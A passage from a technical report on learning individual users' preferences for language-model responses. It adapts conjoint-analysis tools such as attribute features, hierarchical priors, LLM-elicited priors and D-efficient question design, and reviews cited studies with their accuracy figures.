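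A developer could try the same with text by having a language model write four versions of an answer: short and plain, short and detailed, long and plain, long and detailed. But language models rarely change one property alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when told to change only the attribute in question. Comparing an original with its rewrite then also measures the effect of the typing errors.

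Their remedy is to rewrite each response twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites have had their typing errors corrected, so the corrections don't affect the comparison. One test measured the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, whereas the two rewrites correctly suggest that it has no effect. On several leading reward models, the double rewrite also gave a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses.

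The unwanted changes cancel only if they are the same in both directions. This is plausible for typing errors but less so for length, because a model told to lengthen an answer will probably add detail, and one told to shorten it will probably cut detail. Reber and colleagues measured reward models rather than people, but a developer could ask a user to compare the same pairs of rewrites. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60, so expense is no obstacle. Realism is a greater worry, because a long answer with no more detail than a short one is mostly padding, and a user's reaction to padding may reveal little about how long she likes good answers to be.

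### Naming the attributes with a language model

A developer can measure the attributes that responses already have instead of changing the responses. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) does this in a way that closely resembles a conjoint study. Every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 prompts, each with three or four responses to choose from. The method then has four steps.

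1. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without anybody's choices, and lists 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour, technical jargon and the use of analogies.
2. A small language model scores every response on every feature from 1 to 5. The score is an average over the model's probabilities, so a model that puts 40% on a 3 and 60% on a 4 gives 3.6.
3. A logit model finds the 20 weights that make one user's choices most probable. The problem is convex, and fitting eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor.
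4. The weighted sum of scores serves as that user's reward. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward ranks them, and further training makes the best ones more likely.

Thonet and colleagues tested FaST on two questionnaires, with GPT-4o making the choices of simulated users. In DnD, ten characters from a fantasy role-playing game choose between three actions in each of 129 situations. In ELIP, eight users choose between four answers to each of 100 general questions. Each ELIP user prefers either child-friendly or expert answers, either concise or detailed ones, and either humorous or impersonal ones, and the eight users cover every combination. Each method used Phi-4-Mini as the underlying model and learned from 64 choices in DnD or 50 in ELIP. The table shows how often each method then predicted a user's choice on unseen prompts.

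| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Language model shown all the user's choices | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Separate reward model trained for each user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Earlier feature-based method, same 20 features | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The separate reward models had far more parameters and matched at least 96% of the choices they were trained on, so they had fitted the errors too. FaST kept its accuracy on ELIP with as few as 16 answers. Asking GPT-4o for 40 features instead of 20 made no clear difference.

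FaST's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the scores, and fell to 63.9% and 71.0% when Llama-3.2-3B did the scoring, barely above that of reward models built on Llama. Such scoring errors don't arise with the price of a camera, which the researcher knows exactly. Random errors in a feature's scores also pull its weight toward zero, so a user may appear not to care about humour because the scoring model is bad at recognizing it.

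Named features also let a system go beyond the options on the questionnaire. One DnD character, Grog, is an impulsive barbarian, and most of the actions GPT-4o wrote were too careful for him. His choices still showed the direction of his preferences, and a language model trained on his reward produced bolder actions. In 71% of comparisons, a second model rated these as a better fit for him than the actions chosen on his behalf. The average across all characters was 59%.

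These results probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o wrote the responses, named the features and made the choices. People may choose for reasons that GPT-4o wouldn't list. The formula for the weights has no population prior, so with 20 weights and only eight answers, the size of the estimates will usually depend on when the fitting procedure stops. A hierarchical prior would suit this method, since every user has weights on the same 20 named features, but estimating one would take many more than eight or ten users.

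### Extracting directions from preference data

Other methods extract features from the embeddings of responses that people have already compared, so they don't depend on which attributes GPT-4o lists. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one in each of 550,000 comparisons. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and treats each direction as a reward feature.

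The choices have little influence on the directions. Principal component analysis works from the average of z zᵀ, where z is the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping the two responses turns z into −z and leaves z zᵀ unchanged. The choices can affect the result only because Luo and colleagues also subtract the mean of z. So the method finds how responses differ, which may not be how people's tastes differ. If responses vary only slightly in a property that people feel strongly about, that property may not appear among the 100 leading directions that Luo and colleagues use.

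They tested the method on five preferences, such as those for humour and scientific rigour, treating each as a user. Accuracy was 90.0% when only five comparisons were used to set the weights on the directions and a small reward model supplied the embeddings, compared with 71.4% for a single pooled reward. But 100 random directions reached 84.8% in the same test, so most of the gain came from having many directions to reweight. The directions also do not correspond neatly to attributes, as one was the best single predictor of both humour and user-friendliness.

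Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe each embedding difference with a few features. They allow 32 features per data set, of which about four are active in a typical comparison. GPT-5 describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs where a feature is strongly active. A second model applies the description to other pairs, and the team keeps only features whose activity matches the description there. Predictions from these features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Annotators had explained some of their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

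Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a data set can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of choices will reveal a taste for formality. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, which differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses to each prompt with instructions to reflect diverse values, and those responses differ more in content. A developer can check for such variation before paying annotators, much as a conjoint researcher checks a study's design.

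A model can also weight the same features differently for each person. Community Alignment's annotators differed most over whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator a personal weight on this feature, with a normal prior based on the population, improved predictions slightly after up to 16 conversations. Because the features are named, a developer can also personalize layout without personalizing political content.

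### Features inside a reward model

A developer can also put individual weights on a reward model's final hidden layer, or on a few features learned along with the raters' weights, as Barreto and colleagues do. Neither the numbers in that layer nor the learned features have names.

Researchers have studied what these layers contain. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model and identifies features for ethical considerations and for mathematical or programming content. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from a few such features of an ordinary language model. For a test of truthfulness, the features included one for untrue remarks and one for jokes and pranks.

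Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested reward models by keeping each one fixed and training a simple classifier to read six properties from its hidden layer, including correctness, complexity and verbosity. They concluded that reward models often fail to capture several properties at once. But the complexity and verbosity scores are hard to interpret because several quite different models score exactly 90.9% on complexity and about 82.2% on verbosity, which suggests that their classifiers gave the more common label every time.

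Of the three sources, named attributes are the easiest to check and the easiest to fit for a new user, but a model has to score every response on every attribute. Directions from preference data can reveal attributes nobody thought of, if the responses vary in them. Learned hidden features are the most flexible and need the most data.

### The attribute that nobody listed

None of these methods guarantees a complete list. The 20 features that FaST used on ELIP don't include length, although half of the simulated users wanted concise answers. The closest feature is "precision", which covers how precise and detailed an explanation is. Some features, such as a focus on biology, mostly reflect the topic of the question, so they will differ little between answers to the same question.

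When a model leaves out length, the weight on detail absorbs the taste for it. If an extra unit of detail usually comes with b extra units of length, the fitted weight on detail is approximately

w_D + b w_L

Suppose a man likes detail (w_D = 1) and dislikes length (w_L = −0.5), and b is 0.9. The fitted weight on detail is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. This summarizes his reaction to the responses he has seen well, because the more detailed ones were also longer, so a test on held-out comparisons of the same kind won't reveal that length was left out.

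The weight on detail becomes misleading when the relation between detail and length changes, and training the language model can cause that change. Suppose a developer trains the model to maximize the person's reward. The model adds more and more detail, and once it has used the most relevant facts, each further unit of detail takes 2.5 units of length. Each of these units still raises the reward by 0.55 but lowers the person's utility by 0.25, since 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25.

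Randomly assigning levels partly protects conjoint researchers from the effects of omitting an attribute, because the omitted attribute can't vary systematically with the listed ones, although a shopper may still assume that a $300 camera is badly made. The danger is greater for text because the omitted attributes can matter a great deal. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that length, formatting and refusals, which PRISM's opening survey didn't cover, were at least as strongly associated with people's ratings as measures of the attributes it did cover.

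Movva and colleagues found that responses in Community Alignment that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. After reading the examples, the team concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Because relevance is omitted as an attribute, a reward model trained on these choices might penalize sustainability where it matters.

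Adding length to the model removes the bias but brings back the first problem of separating two correlated weights. With 20 answers, ρ = 0.9 and no prior, leaving length out gives a lower squared error for the weight on detail unless the weight on length is above about 1 in absolute value. With 200 answers the threshold falls to about 0.3. Putting a prior on the weight on length is a better compromise than dropping length, because the estimate can move away from the prior as answers accumulate. Movva and colleagues control for the difference in word count in all their regressions, which is easy with thousands of comparisons from many people.

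### Weights that depend on the prompt

A conjoint study covers one product category, and a shopper's part-worths for cameras aren't expected to apply to tents, but a chatbot handles requests of every kind. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users and visitors to LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, favoured flippant jokes, while annotators in a data set about helpful and harmless assistants disliked them. Both the people and the prompts differed, so this comparison can't show how much one person's tastes change with the request.

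Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, modelled both kinds of variation with 115,396 LMArena votes. They reduced each prompt to three scores, h(x), chosen for how well they predict which response features win. A user's weights on thirteen features, such as length, tables and emoji, are then

w_u(x) = w̄ + B h(x) + ν_u

where w̄ is the average for a typical prompt, B describes how the prompt shifts everybody's weights, and ν_u is the user's own departure from the average. They treat accuracy differently. There the prompt multiplies the user's weight, so someone who cares twice as much as average about accuracy does so for every prompt.

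The developer can learn B from all users' votes, so a new user needs no extra answers for it. Each user has 17 personal tastes: 13 for the features, three for attributes of the language model and one for accuracy. If users also differed in how they reacted to the three prompt scores, each would have 17 × 4 = 68. Even with 17, Fradkin and colleagues found in simulation that learning from 40 choices gave only 58% of the possible gain from knowing a user's tastes in addition to the prompt. The real figure is uncertain because the model treats each vote separately, so it estimates how users differ from single choices among two responses and "both bad", and from an assumed shape for the distribution of tastes.

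A simple case shows when it is better to fit a separate weight for each kind of prompt. Suppose a user has given 20 answers, five for each of four kinds of prompt, and the only feature differs by 1 in every comparison. A single weight for all prompts has an error variance of about 0.2, and separate weights have about 0.8 each. If the user's true weight varies between kinds of prompt with variance t, using a single weight adds 0.75t to the mean squared error, so separate weights are better only if t exceeds 0.8. If the variance between people is 1, one person's weight would have to vary between kinds of prompt almost as much as weights vary between people. With 200 answers, t has to exceed only 0.08. A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two options, because it shrinks each prompt-specific weight toward the user's overall weight.

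Another option is to define the feature relative to the prompt. Instead of counting words, a scoring model could rate whether a response is longer or shorter than the request calls for. A single weight might then work for both tutorials and condolence notes. This requires no extra comparisons from the user, but it assumes that people agree on how the right length changes with the request. A user who wants longer tutorials than most people but shorter condolence notes would still need at least two weights.

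## Priors from stated preferences, user profiles and language models

A population prior gives every new user the same starting weights, and a developer can estimate one only from earlier users who made similar comparisons. But before a new user has compared anything, the developer can ask her what she cares about, look at facts such as her age or job, or have a language model guess her preferences from a description. Any of these can supply a prior mean specific to her, though deciding how wide the prior around that mean should be is harder.

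### Asking people what matters

Conjoint analysts call direct questions about preferences *self-explicated*. A respondent rates how desirable each level of an attribute is, then rates how much it would matter to her to move from the attribute's worst level to its best. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, calculate the part-worth of level k of attribute j as

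W_j × D_jk / 10

D_jk is the desirability of the level, rescaled from 0 to 10, and W_j is the importance of the attribute, rescaled so that all importances sum to 100. If the camera shopper gives price an importance of 30 and rates $400 at 6, that price has a part-worth of 18. Each answer helps determine only one number, so the method can handle many attributes. The scale of the part-worths is arbitrary, so an analyst using them in the logit formula must still estimate a multiplier from some choices.

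The importance ratings are the weak point, because respondents lose nothing by calling an attribute important. They tend to call all of them important, so the estimates come out too similar. Asking people to divide 100 points among the attributes forces them to make trade-offs, but few can do this sensibly with ten or more attributes.

*Hybrid* methods add some judgments of whole or partial products. In the credit card study, for example, each respondent also rated eight cards. Johnson's adaptive interview is a hybrid too. Sawtooth Software's *Which Conjoint Method Should I Use?* (2020) lists the interview's four stages: the respondent rates the levels, rates the attributes' importance, compares pairs of partly described products, and judges a few concepts used for calibration.

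Adding comparisons to the ratings may not improve predictions. Netzer and Srinivasan call the earlier evidence mixed. They tested the question with digital cameras that varied in 12 attributes, trying to predict which of four cameras each person would rank first. The ratings alone were right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding 21 graded comparisons gave 40% with Johnson's method and 44% with the fast polyhedral method, a later way of choosing the questions. They note that Srinivasan and Park found much the same in 1997.

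Better direct questions helped a good deal more. In *adaptive self-explication*, the respondent ranks the attributes and then divides 100 points between two of them at a time. If she gives 80 points to a long zoom and 20 to a low price, then

log W_zoom − log W_price = log(80/20)

and an ordinary regression can combine several such answers and supply standard errors. Twelve attributes make 66 pairs, but because the ranking is known, the method can ask about a few pairs and interpolate the rest. It predicted 61% of first choices. The ranking and a single question about points were enough for 52%, and five to seven questions did about as well as the full set.

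With laptops that varied in 14 attributes, the new method got 54% and Johnson's got 46%. Re-estimating both with hierarchical Bayes narrowed the gap to 55% against 51%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only about 50 to 65 people, and the rival methods used graded comparisons of partial descriptions. Netzer and Srinivasan left a test against choice-based surveys to others, so their results support direct questions over hybrids when there are many attributes, but not over choice tasks.

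Sawtooth Software itself warns that the importance questions in Johnson's method have caused problems when researchers administered them badly. It also reports that use of the method had fallen to 5% of its customers' conjoint studies.

A chatbot could ask a new user to rank the 20 features that FaST uses by importance, so that she doesn't have to read pairs of long answers. But to judge how important a feature is, she has to consider a change from one level of it to another. Everyone understands a price change from $500 to $300, but "from little detail to a lot" means different things to different people, so the developer would need to show an example of each level.

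### Facts about the user

A hierarchical model can use facts about a person by letting the prior mean depend on them:

w_u ~ N(μ + Δz_u, Σ)

Here z_u lists the facts about user u, and Δ describes how each fact shifts each average weight. The analyst estimates Δ along with μ and Σ. Two people with the same facts start from the same mean, and their estimates then diverge if they give different answers.

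The value of this shift depends on how much of the variation in tastes the facts explain. Suppose half the users are students, who give worked examples an average weight of 0.8, while the others average 0.4, and the variance over all users is 1. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.04 of that variance, or 4%. In general, if facts explain a share R² of a weight's variance v, they carry as much information about the weight as

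4R² / (v(1 − R²))

comparisons that are close calls and differ by 1 in that feature alone. For the students this is 0.17, about a sixth of one comparison. The facts may bear on every weight at once, however, so with 20 weights they could be worth about three comparisons in total, which is useful to someone who has made none. A direct rating that explained half the variance would be worth four comparisons for each weight.

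Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, fitted hierarchical Bayes with and without such facts to seven sets of choices about travel, products and finance. Before a new user had made any choice, the facts raised accuracy by 7.9 points for beer, 7.2 for trips in London and 1.8 for intercity travel in Switzerland. In the other four data sets the change was under half a point. The facts that helped most were probably not demographic in the narrow sense. The beer survey recorded how often people bought beer and what they usually paid, and the London data recorded driving licences, household cars and free travel passes. For credit cards, where the only facts were age, gender and income, accuracy rose by 0.4 points. (The analysis used a tight prior on Δ, which may have held back some of the gains.)

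Demographic details have also done little for language models that judge text responses. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Llama models predict which response a PRISM user would prefer, with and without the user's demographic details. The details raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% for the smallest model and from 52.8% to 54.1% for the middle one, but lowered it from 54.4% to 53.9% for the largest.

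### Trade-offs stated by a language model

A developer with no earlier users can't estimate μ, Δ or Σ. Arcanjo and colleagues' method, *Agentic-Priors*, uses a language model to supply the mean instead. It prompts the model for trade-offs rather than logit coefficients, which have no natural unit.

1. The prompt describes the choice and, if the developer has them, some facts about the user. In one example a woman aged 39 to 54 commutes in Switzerland, pays her own fare, and can go by train, by car or by Swissmetro, a proposed underground maglev.
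2. The language model states how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how many extra francs she would pay for the train or the car over Swissmetro if time and cost were equal.
3. Fixed formulas turn these amounts into coefficients. If the coefficient on cost is −1 per franc, a value of V francs per hour gives −V/60 per minute, so 30 francs an hour becomes −0.5. Each coefficient is then multiplied by the standard deviation of its attribute and divided by that of cost. If these were 60 minutes and 50 francs, the time coefficient would become −0.5 × 60/50 = −0.6, and the cost coefficient would stay at −1.
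4. The results become the mean of a normal prior, with a variance of 1 for every coefficient and no correlations. The user's choices then update this prior by Bayes' theorem.

The language model therefore supplies only the ratios between weights. The overall scale of the weights comes from the assumption that raising the cost by one standard deviation lowers everyone's utility by 1. If people answer more or less consistently than this assumption implies, the prior can rank the options correctly but give them the wrong probabilities.

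Arcanjo and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, and tested the priors on 100 held-out users from each data set. The credit card data come from Allenby and Ginter's 1995 survey. The public version disguises the actual rates and fees, so there the model rated each level from −100 to 100. These are the accuracies before a user's first choice:

| Choices about | Prior centred on zero | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors, task only | Agentic-Priors with user facts | Hierarchical Bayes with user facts |
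|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 69.3% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 22.9% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| New cars, US | 33.6% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Petrol or electric cars | 48.5% | 41.1% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 27.3% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

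With user facts, Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed, zero-centred prior by 5 to 40 points. The two largest gains, on the two travel data sets, somewhat overstate the benefit because the uninformed prior did worse than guessing there. It favoured options with extreme attributes, which are very good under some randomly drawn weights and very bad under others, because averaging over the draws favours such options. Guessing scores 35% on Swiss travel and 25% on London trips, so the gains over guessing are about 27 and 37 points.

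AutoElicit, which Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi published in 2025, asks a language model directly for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. It asks in 100 different wordings and combines the replies into one normal prior for all users. Arcanjo and colleagues had to adapt it because it was designed for ordinary and logistic regression. Their version was significantly more accurate than Agentic-Priors for Swiss travel and significantly less accurate for London trips, electric cars and beer. Its probabilities were poor, with a worse *log-loss* than the uninformed prior on six of the seven data sets. Log-loss is the average negative log of the probability that a model gave to the option people chose.

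Another alternative was to give the language model the facts about the user and have it predict the user's choices directly. This was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors at cold start, and never significantly better.

Agentic-Priors contributed mostly general knowledge of the task. The user facts helped for travel and beer, but for credit cards the model did significantly better without them, possibly because it inferred too much from a customer's age, gender and income.

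### How many surveyed users the guess replaces

Hierarchical Bayes did better than the language model on every data set in the table. Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted hierarchical models to small surveys to find how many respondents these models needed to outperform the language model's prior (Agentic-Priors). Measured by log-loss, the number was about 6 for Chinese cars, 7 for American cars, 10 to 18 for travel, electric cars and credit cards, and 38 for beer. Measured by accuracy, it was at most about 6, except for beer, where the estimate was 65 with an interval from 19 to 432.

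Even these small numbers may overstate the value of the language model's prior. For Chinese cars, its log-loss was slightly higher than the uninformed prior's, but it still counted as being worth six respondents because hierarchical models fitted to so few people are badly overconfident. An analyst with only ten respondents could choose tighter priors for μ and Σ than the software's defaults, which would probably reduce the number of respondents needed to match the language model's prior. All seven data sets are also public, so the language model's training data may have included published estimates from some of them, which would not be available for a new task.

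### Why the stated uncertainty was useless

Agentic-Priors fixes the variance at 1. Arcanjo and colleagues chose this value after trying to get the uncertainty from the language model. On the Swiss travel data, they asked it for a plausible range around each trade-off. Over six choices, log-loss fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 with those ranges, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed variance. The ranges had to be about 16 times wider for the prior to learn as fast, which raised its log-loss before the first choice to 0.98.

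Suppose people's weights vary around the language model's estimate with a standard deviation of 1, but the model outputs a standard deviation of 1/16. The prior then has a precision of 256, while a close comparison between options that differ by 1 in the feature adds at most 0.25. The user would have to answer about 1,000 questions before her choices counted as much as the model's estimate.

Asking the model repeatedly didn't solve the problem. When Arcanjo and colleagues used the spread of eight replies as the uncertainty, accuracy at cold start rose from 62.5% to 70.1%, but log-loss after six choices was 0.77 instead of 0.62. The spread measures how much the model's wording varies between runs, which is much less than travellers differ from each other.

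They also swapped the covariances of the two priors to find out why hierarchical Bayes did better. Before the first choice, combining the language model's mean with the hierarchical Bayes covariance changed accuracy by at most two points, so the gap at that stage comes from the mean. The covariance matters more afterwards. For credit cards, after 11 choices, accuracy with the language model's mean was 70.9% with the fixed variance and 77.5% with the hierarchical Bayes covariance, compared with 77.9% for the full hierarchical model. Each choice in that survey involved only two attributes, so under a prior with no correlations it gives no information about the others.

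The combination this suggests, a language model's mean with a covariance from real users, is rarely useful, because a developer with enough data to estimate the covariance can usually estimate the mean from it too. With 25 or more respondents, the survey's own mean gave a log-loss at least as good as the language model's mean on every data set.

None of these data sets contains text responses, and nobody knows how well a language model can guess a reader's trade-offs. The method needs a list of measured features, such as those from FaST, and a unit, which could be length instead of money. The −100 to 100 ratings would also work, but when Arcanjo and colleagues used them on the credit card data, log-loss improved only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.672.

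### Turning a user's history into text

A language model can also describe a user in words, which the reward model then interprets. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train two models together using a method called PLUS. For PRISM, a summarizer receives three of a user's past comparisons and writes a summary z of under 100 words. The reward model scores each response given the prompt and z, and is trained in the usual way to assign a higher probability to the user's choice in a further comparison. The summarizer is trained by reinforcement learning with the log of that probability as its reward, so summaries that help predict the choice receive a higher reward. Training alternates between the two models.

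This training matters because an untrained summarizer often picks out the wrong preference. In one test, each simulated user wanted to hear about either cats or dogs, but some of the untrained summarizer's summaries described a taste for short, factual text instead. A harder test used UltraFeedback, a large set of responses with AI-generated grades, and simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. PLUS correctly predicted 69.4% of their choices, compared with 58.1% for a pooled model and 59.9% with an untrained summarizer. Summaries by GPT-4o did no better than those by the untrained summarizer, even with a larger reward model. PLUS can also work from ordinary conversations, in which the user never rejected anything, and its accuracy was then 68.3%.

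The results for real people are mixed. On new conversations by PRISM users from the training data, PLUS reached 62.9% and the pooled model 59.8%. On 308 new users, the pooled model did better, with 62.9% against 59.7% for PLUS. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the data set being small relative to the variety of its users. A hierarchical model given three comparisons would stay close to the population mean, but PLUS has no explicit shrinkage, so a misleading summary can distort its predictions for a new user.

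Given the summaries, GPT-4o wrote answers that beat its default answers 72% of the time. The judge was a reward model conditioned on users' survey answers about themselves, and it predicted new users' actual choices slightly worse than the pooled model did. Answers written from another user's summary might also have beaten the default, so the 72% is weak evidence of personalization.

SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, changes only the prompt. It typically uses 5 to 15 comparisons from a user and sets some aside for checking.

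1. A language model guesses which response the user preferred in each of the other comparisons and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, repeats this on ten random subsets, and keeps the set that best predicts the comparisons set aside.
2. The language model writes a persona, a short description of the user, from the surviving explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method searches in the same way for the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

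A language model then uses the persona and examples to judge new responses. Ryan and colleagues tested this on users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), and kept mainly comparisons on which automatic judges disagreed. On Chatbot Arena, the largest Llama model was 62.0% accurate with the persona and examples. The same model was 56.7% accurate with no information about the user and 57.6% accurate with a running list of facts from earlier conversations.

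The persona contributed none of that gain. Examples alone also gave 62.0%, and the persona alone gave 53.7%, lower than using neither. The largest model also did best with examples alone on PRISM. Personas were more useful to the middle-sized model, but the margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about four points.

A pooled reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data did much better than any of these judges, with 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised these figures to 72.2% and 64.0%, well within the margin of error, and usually made smaller reward models slightly worse. SynthesizeMe therefore makes most sense for a developer who can't fine-tune a reward model.

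### What a written summary loses and adds

A written summary usually leaves out how strong the evidence is. If one user has chosen the longer response in two of three comparisons and another in 20 of 30, "usually prefers longer responses" describes both. Suppose the weight on length has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the responses in each comparison differ in length by 1. The most probable weight is then about 0.29 for the first user, with a standard deviation of about 0.76, and about 0.60 for the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. One more answer should therefore change the first user's estimate much more than the second's.

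The reward model in PLUS learns how much weight to give summaries on average, since overconfident predictions raise its loss. But all the PRISM summaries came from three comparisons, so a reward model trained on them can't learn to give more weight to a summary of 30. A developer could vary the number of comparisons in training and include it in the summary. Relying on the summarizer's own confidence estimates would probably be a mistake, given how narrow the ranges were in the travel study.

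People can read a summary of someone's preferences, and it can include conditions that a single weight can't, such as a wish for several sources when comparing charities. It can also work with other models. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts built with a small model still helped a larger one. But a readable summary may fit almost anybody. They had GPT-4o-mini compare personas with what PRISM users had written about their own wishes. The largest Llama model's personas matched the right user 56% of the time and a random user about 46% of the time.

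Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit or delete parts of their summaries, which would also give them some control over private information. They didn't test how edits affect accuracy. An edit is a self-explicated answer, so it may have the same problem of flat ratings. In PRISM's opening survey, for example, one user rated six of eight chatbot qualities 100 out of 100 and the other two 87 and 89. To predict her choices, a developer could treat such statements as a prior mean and estimate the prior's variance from how well other users' statements matched their choices. An explicit instruction to keep answers short is different, because the user may want the chatbot to follow it even if she often chooses longer responses.

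## Choosing which comparisons to ask

An analyst can use a good prior to make up for answers a person hasn't given, and can also choose questions whose answers are more informative. Some comparisons can be much more informative than others, and statistical theory provides a measure of this that the analyst can calculate before anyone answers.

### The information in one comparison

Let d = z_1 − z_2 be the difference between the two options' attributes, so that a person with weights w picks the first option with probability p = σ(w · d). Let a be 1 if she picks the first and 0 if she picks the second. The log probability of her answer is

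a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to w gives (a − p) d, and differentiating again gives −p(1 − p) d dᵀ. The *outer product* d dᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row j and column k is d_j d_k. The second derivative measures how sharply the log probability curves. The sharper the curve, the fewer weights fit the answer well. With the sign reversed, it is the *Fisher information*:

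I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The information does not depend on the answer a, so the analyst can compute it from d and a guess at the weights w. Information adds up over questions, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

For a given d, only the factor p(1 − p) varies. It is 0.25 for a 50/50 question and 0.09 for a 90/10 question, so it takes nearly three 90/10 questions to learn as much as one 50/50 question. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares one-sided questions to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Conjoint researchers therefore aim for *utility balance*, choosing options that the current estimate rates as nearly equal.

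Balance helps only if the options also differ. Two identical responses are perfectly balanced, but d is zero, so comparing them gives no information. With only one weight, a comparison can't have both a large difference and perfect balance. The best compromise is a utility difference of about 2.4, at which the person picks the higher-utility option 92% of the time. With several attributes, the analyst can get both by setting a large advantage in one attribute against a large advantage in another. For the camera shopper, who values a long zoom at $444, a choice between the long zoom and a $444 discount is balanced even though the cameras differ a great deal.

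A questionnaire of only perfectly balanced questions reveals a person's trade-offs but not the scale of her weights, because when w · d is zero, doubling all the weights leaves every choice probability at one half. Knowing the trade-offs is enough for best-of-N selection, but a developer who wants to train a model on the reward also needs some one-sided questions.

### D-efficiency and the unknown weights

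Because information is a matrix, an analyst who wants to compare two questionnaires has to reduce it to one number. *D-efficiency* uses the determinant of the total information, usually taking its k-th root when there are k weights. At a given confidence level, the weights that fit the answers form an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant. A D-efficient questionnaire therefore makes the joint uncertainty about the weights small. (A-optimality, an alternative, minimizes the sum of the variances, and G-optimality minimizes the largest variance among the predictions.)

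Suppose responses differ in whether they include a worked example and whether they are long. One questionnaire varies one property at a time, with d = (1, 0) and then d = (0, 1). Another varies both at once, first comparing a long response with an example to a short one without, d = (1, 1), and then a short response with an example to a long one without, d = (1, −1). If the user doesn't care about either property, they are equally likely to choose either response in every comparison, and the determinant is 0.0625 for the first questionnaire and 0.25 for the second. The second is better because each choice gives information about both weights.

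Now suppose that the user gives examples a weight of 3 and length a weight of 0. Both questions in the second questionnaire compare an answer with an example to one without, so the user would choose the answer with the example about 95% of the time. In the first questionnaire, this is true only of the question about examples. The determinant is now 0.0113 for the first questionnaire and 0.0082 for the second, so the first is better.

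The best design therefore depends on the weights that the study is supposed to estimate. Researchers usually get around this by assuming that all options are equally likely to be chosen, which is true if every weight is zero. Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), note that orthogonal designs are optimal only in that case and move further from optimal as preferences get stronger.

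### Questionnaires tuned to a pretest

An analyst who has a rough idea of the average weights, from a small pretest or from managers' judgment, can design a better questionnaire. Huber and Zwerina (1996) start from an orthogonal questionnaire and improve it with two operations. *Relabelling* exchanges the levels of an attribute throughout the questionnaire, for example by changing every $300 to $500 and every $500 to $300. *Swapping* exchanges a level between two options in a single question. The computer keeps any change that raises the determinant at the pretest weights, and stops when no further change raises it.

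Suppose a question offers a light $300 camera with a long zoom and a heavy $500 camera with a short one. With the shopper's part-worths, the first camera's utility is 3.2 higher, so she picks it 96% of the time, and p(1 − p) is 0.038. Swapping the zooms gives the two cameras from the beginning of this report, whose utilities differ by 0.8. This raises p(1 − p) to 0.214, more than five times its earlier value, although the cameras still differ by the same amount on each attribute.

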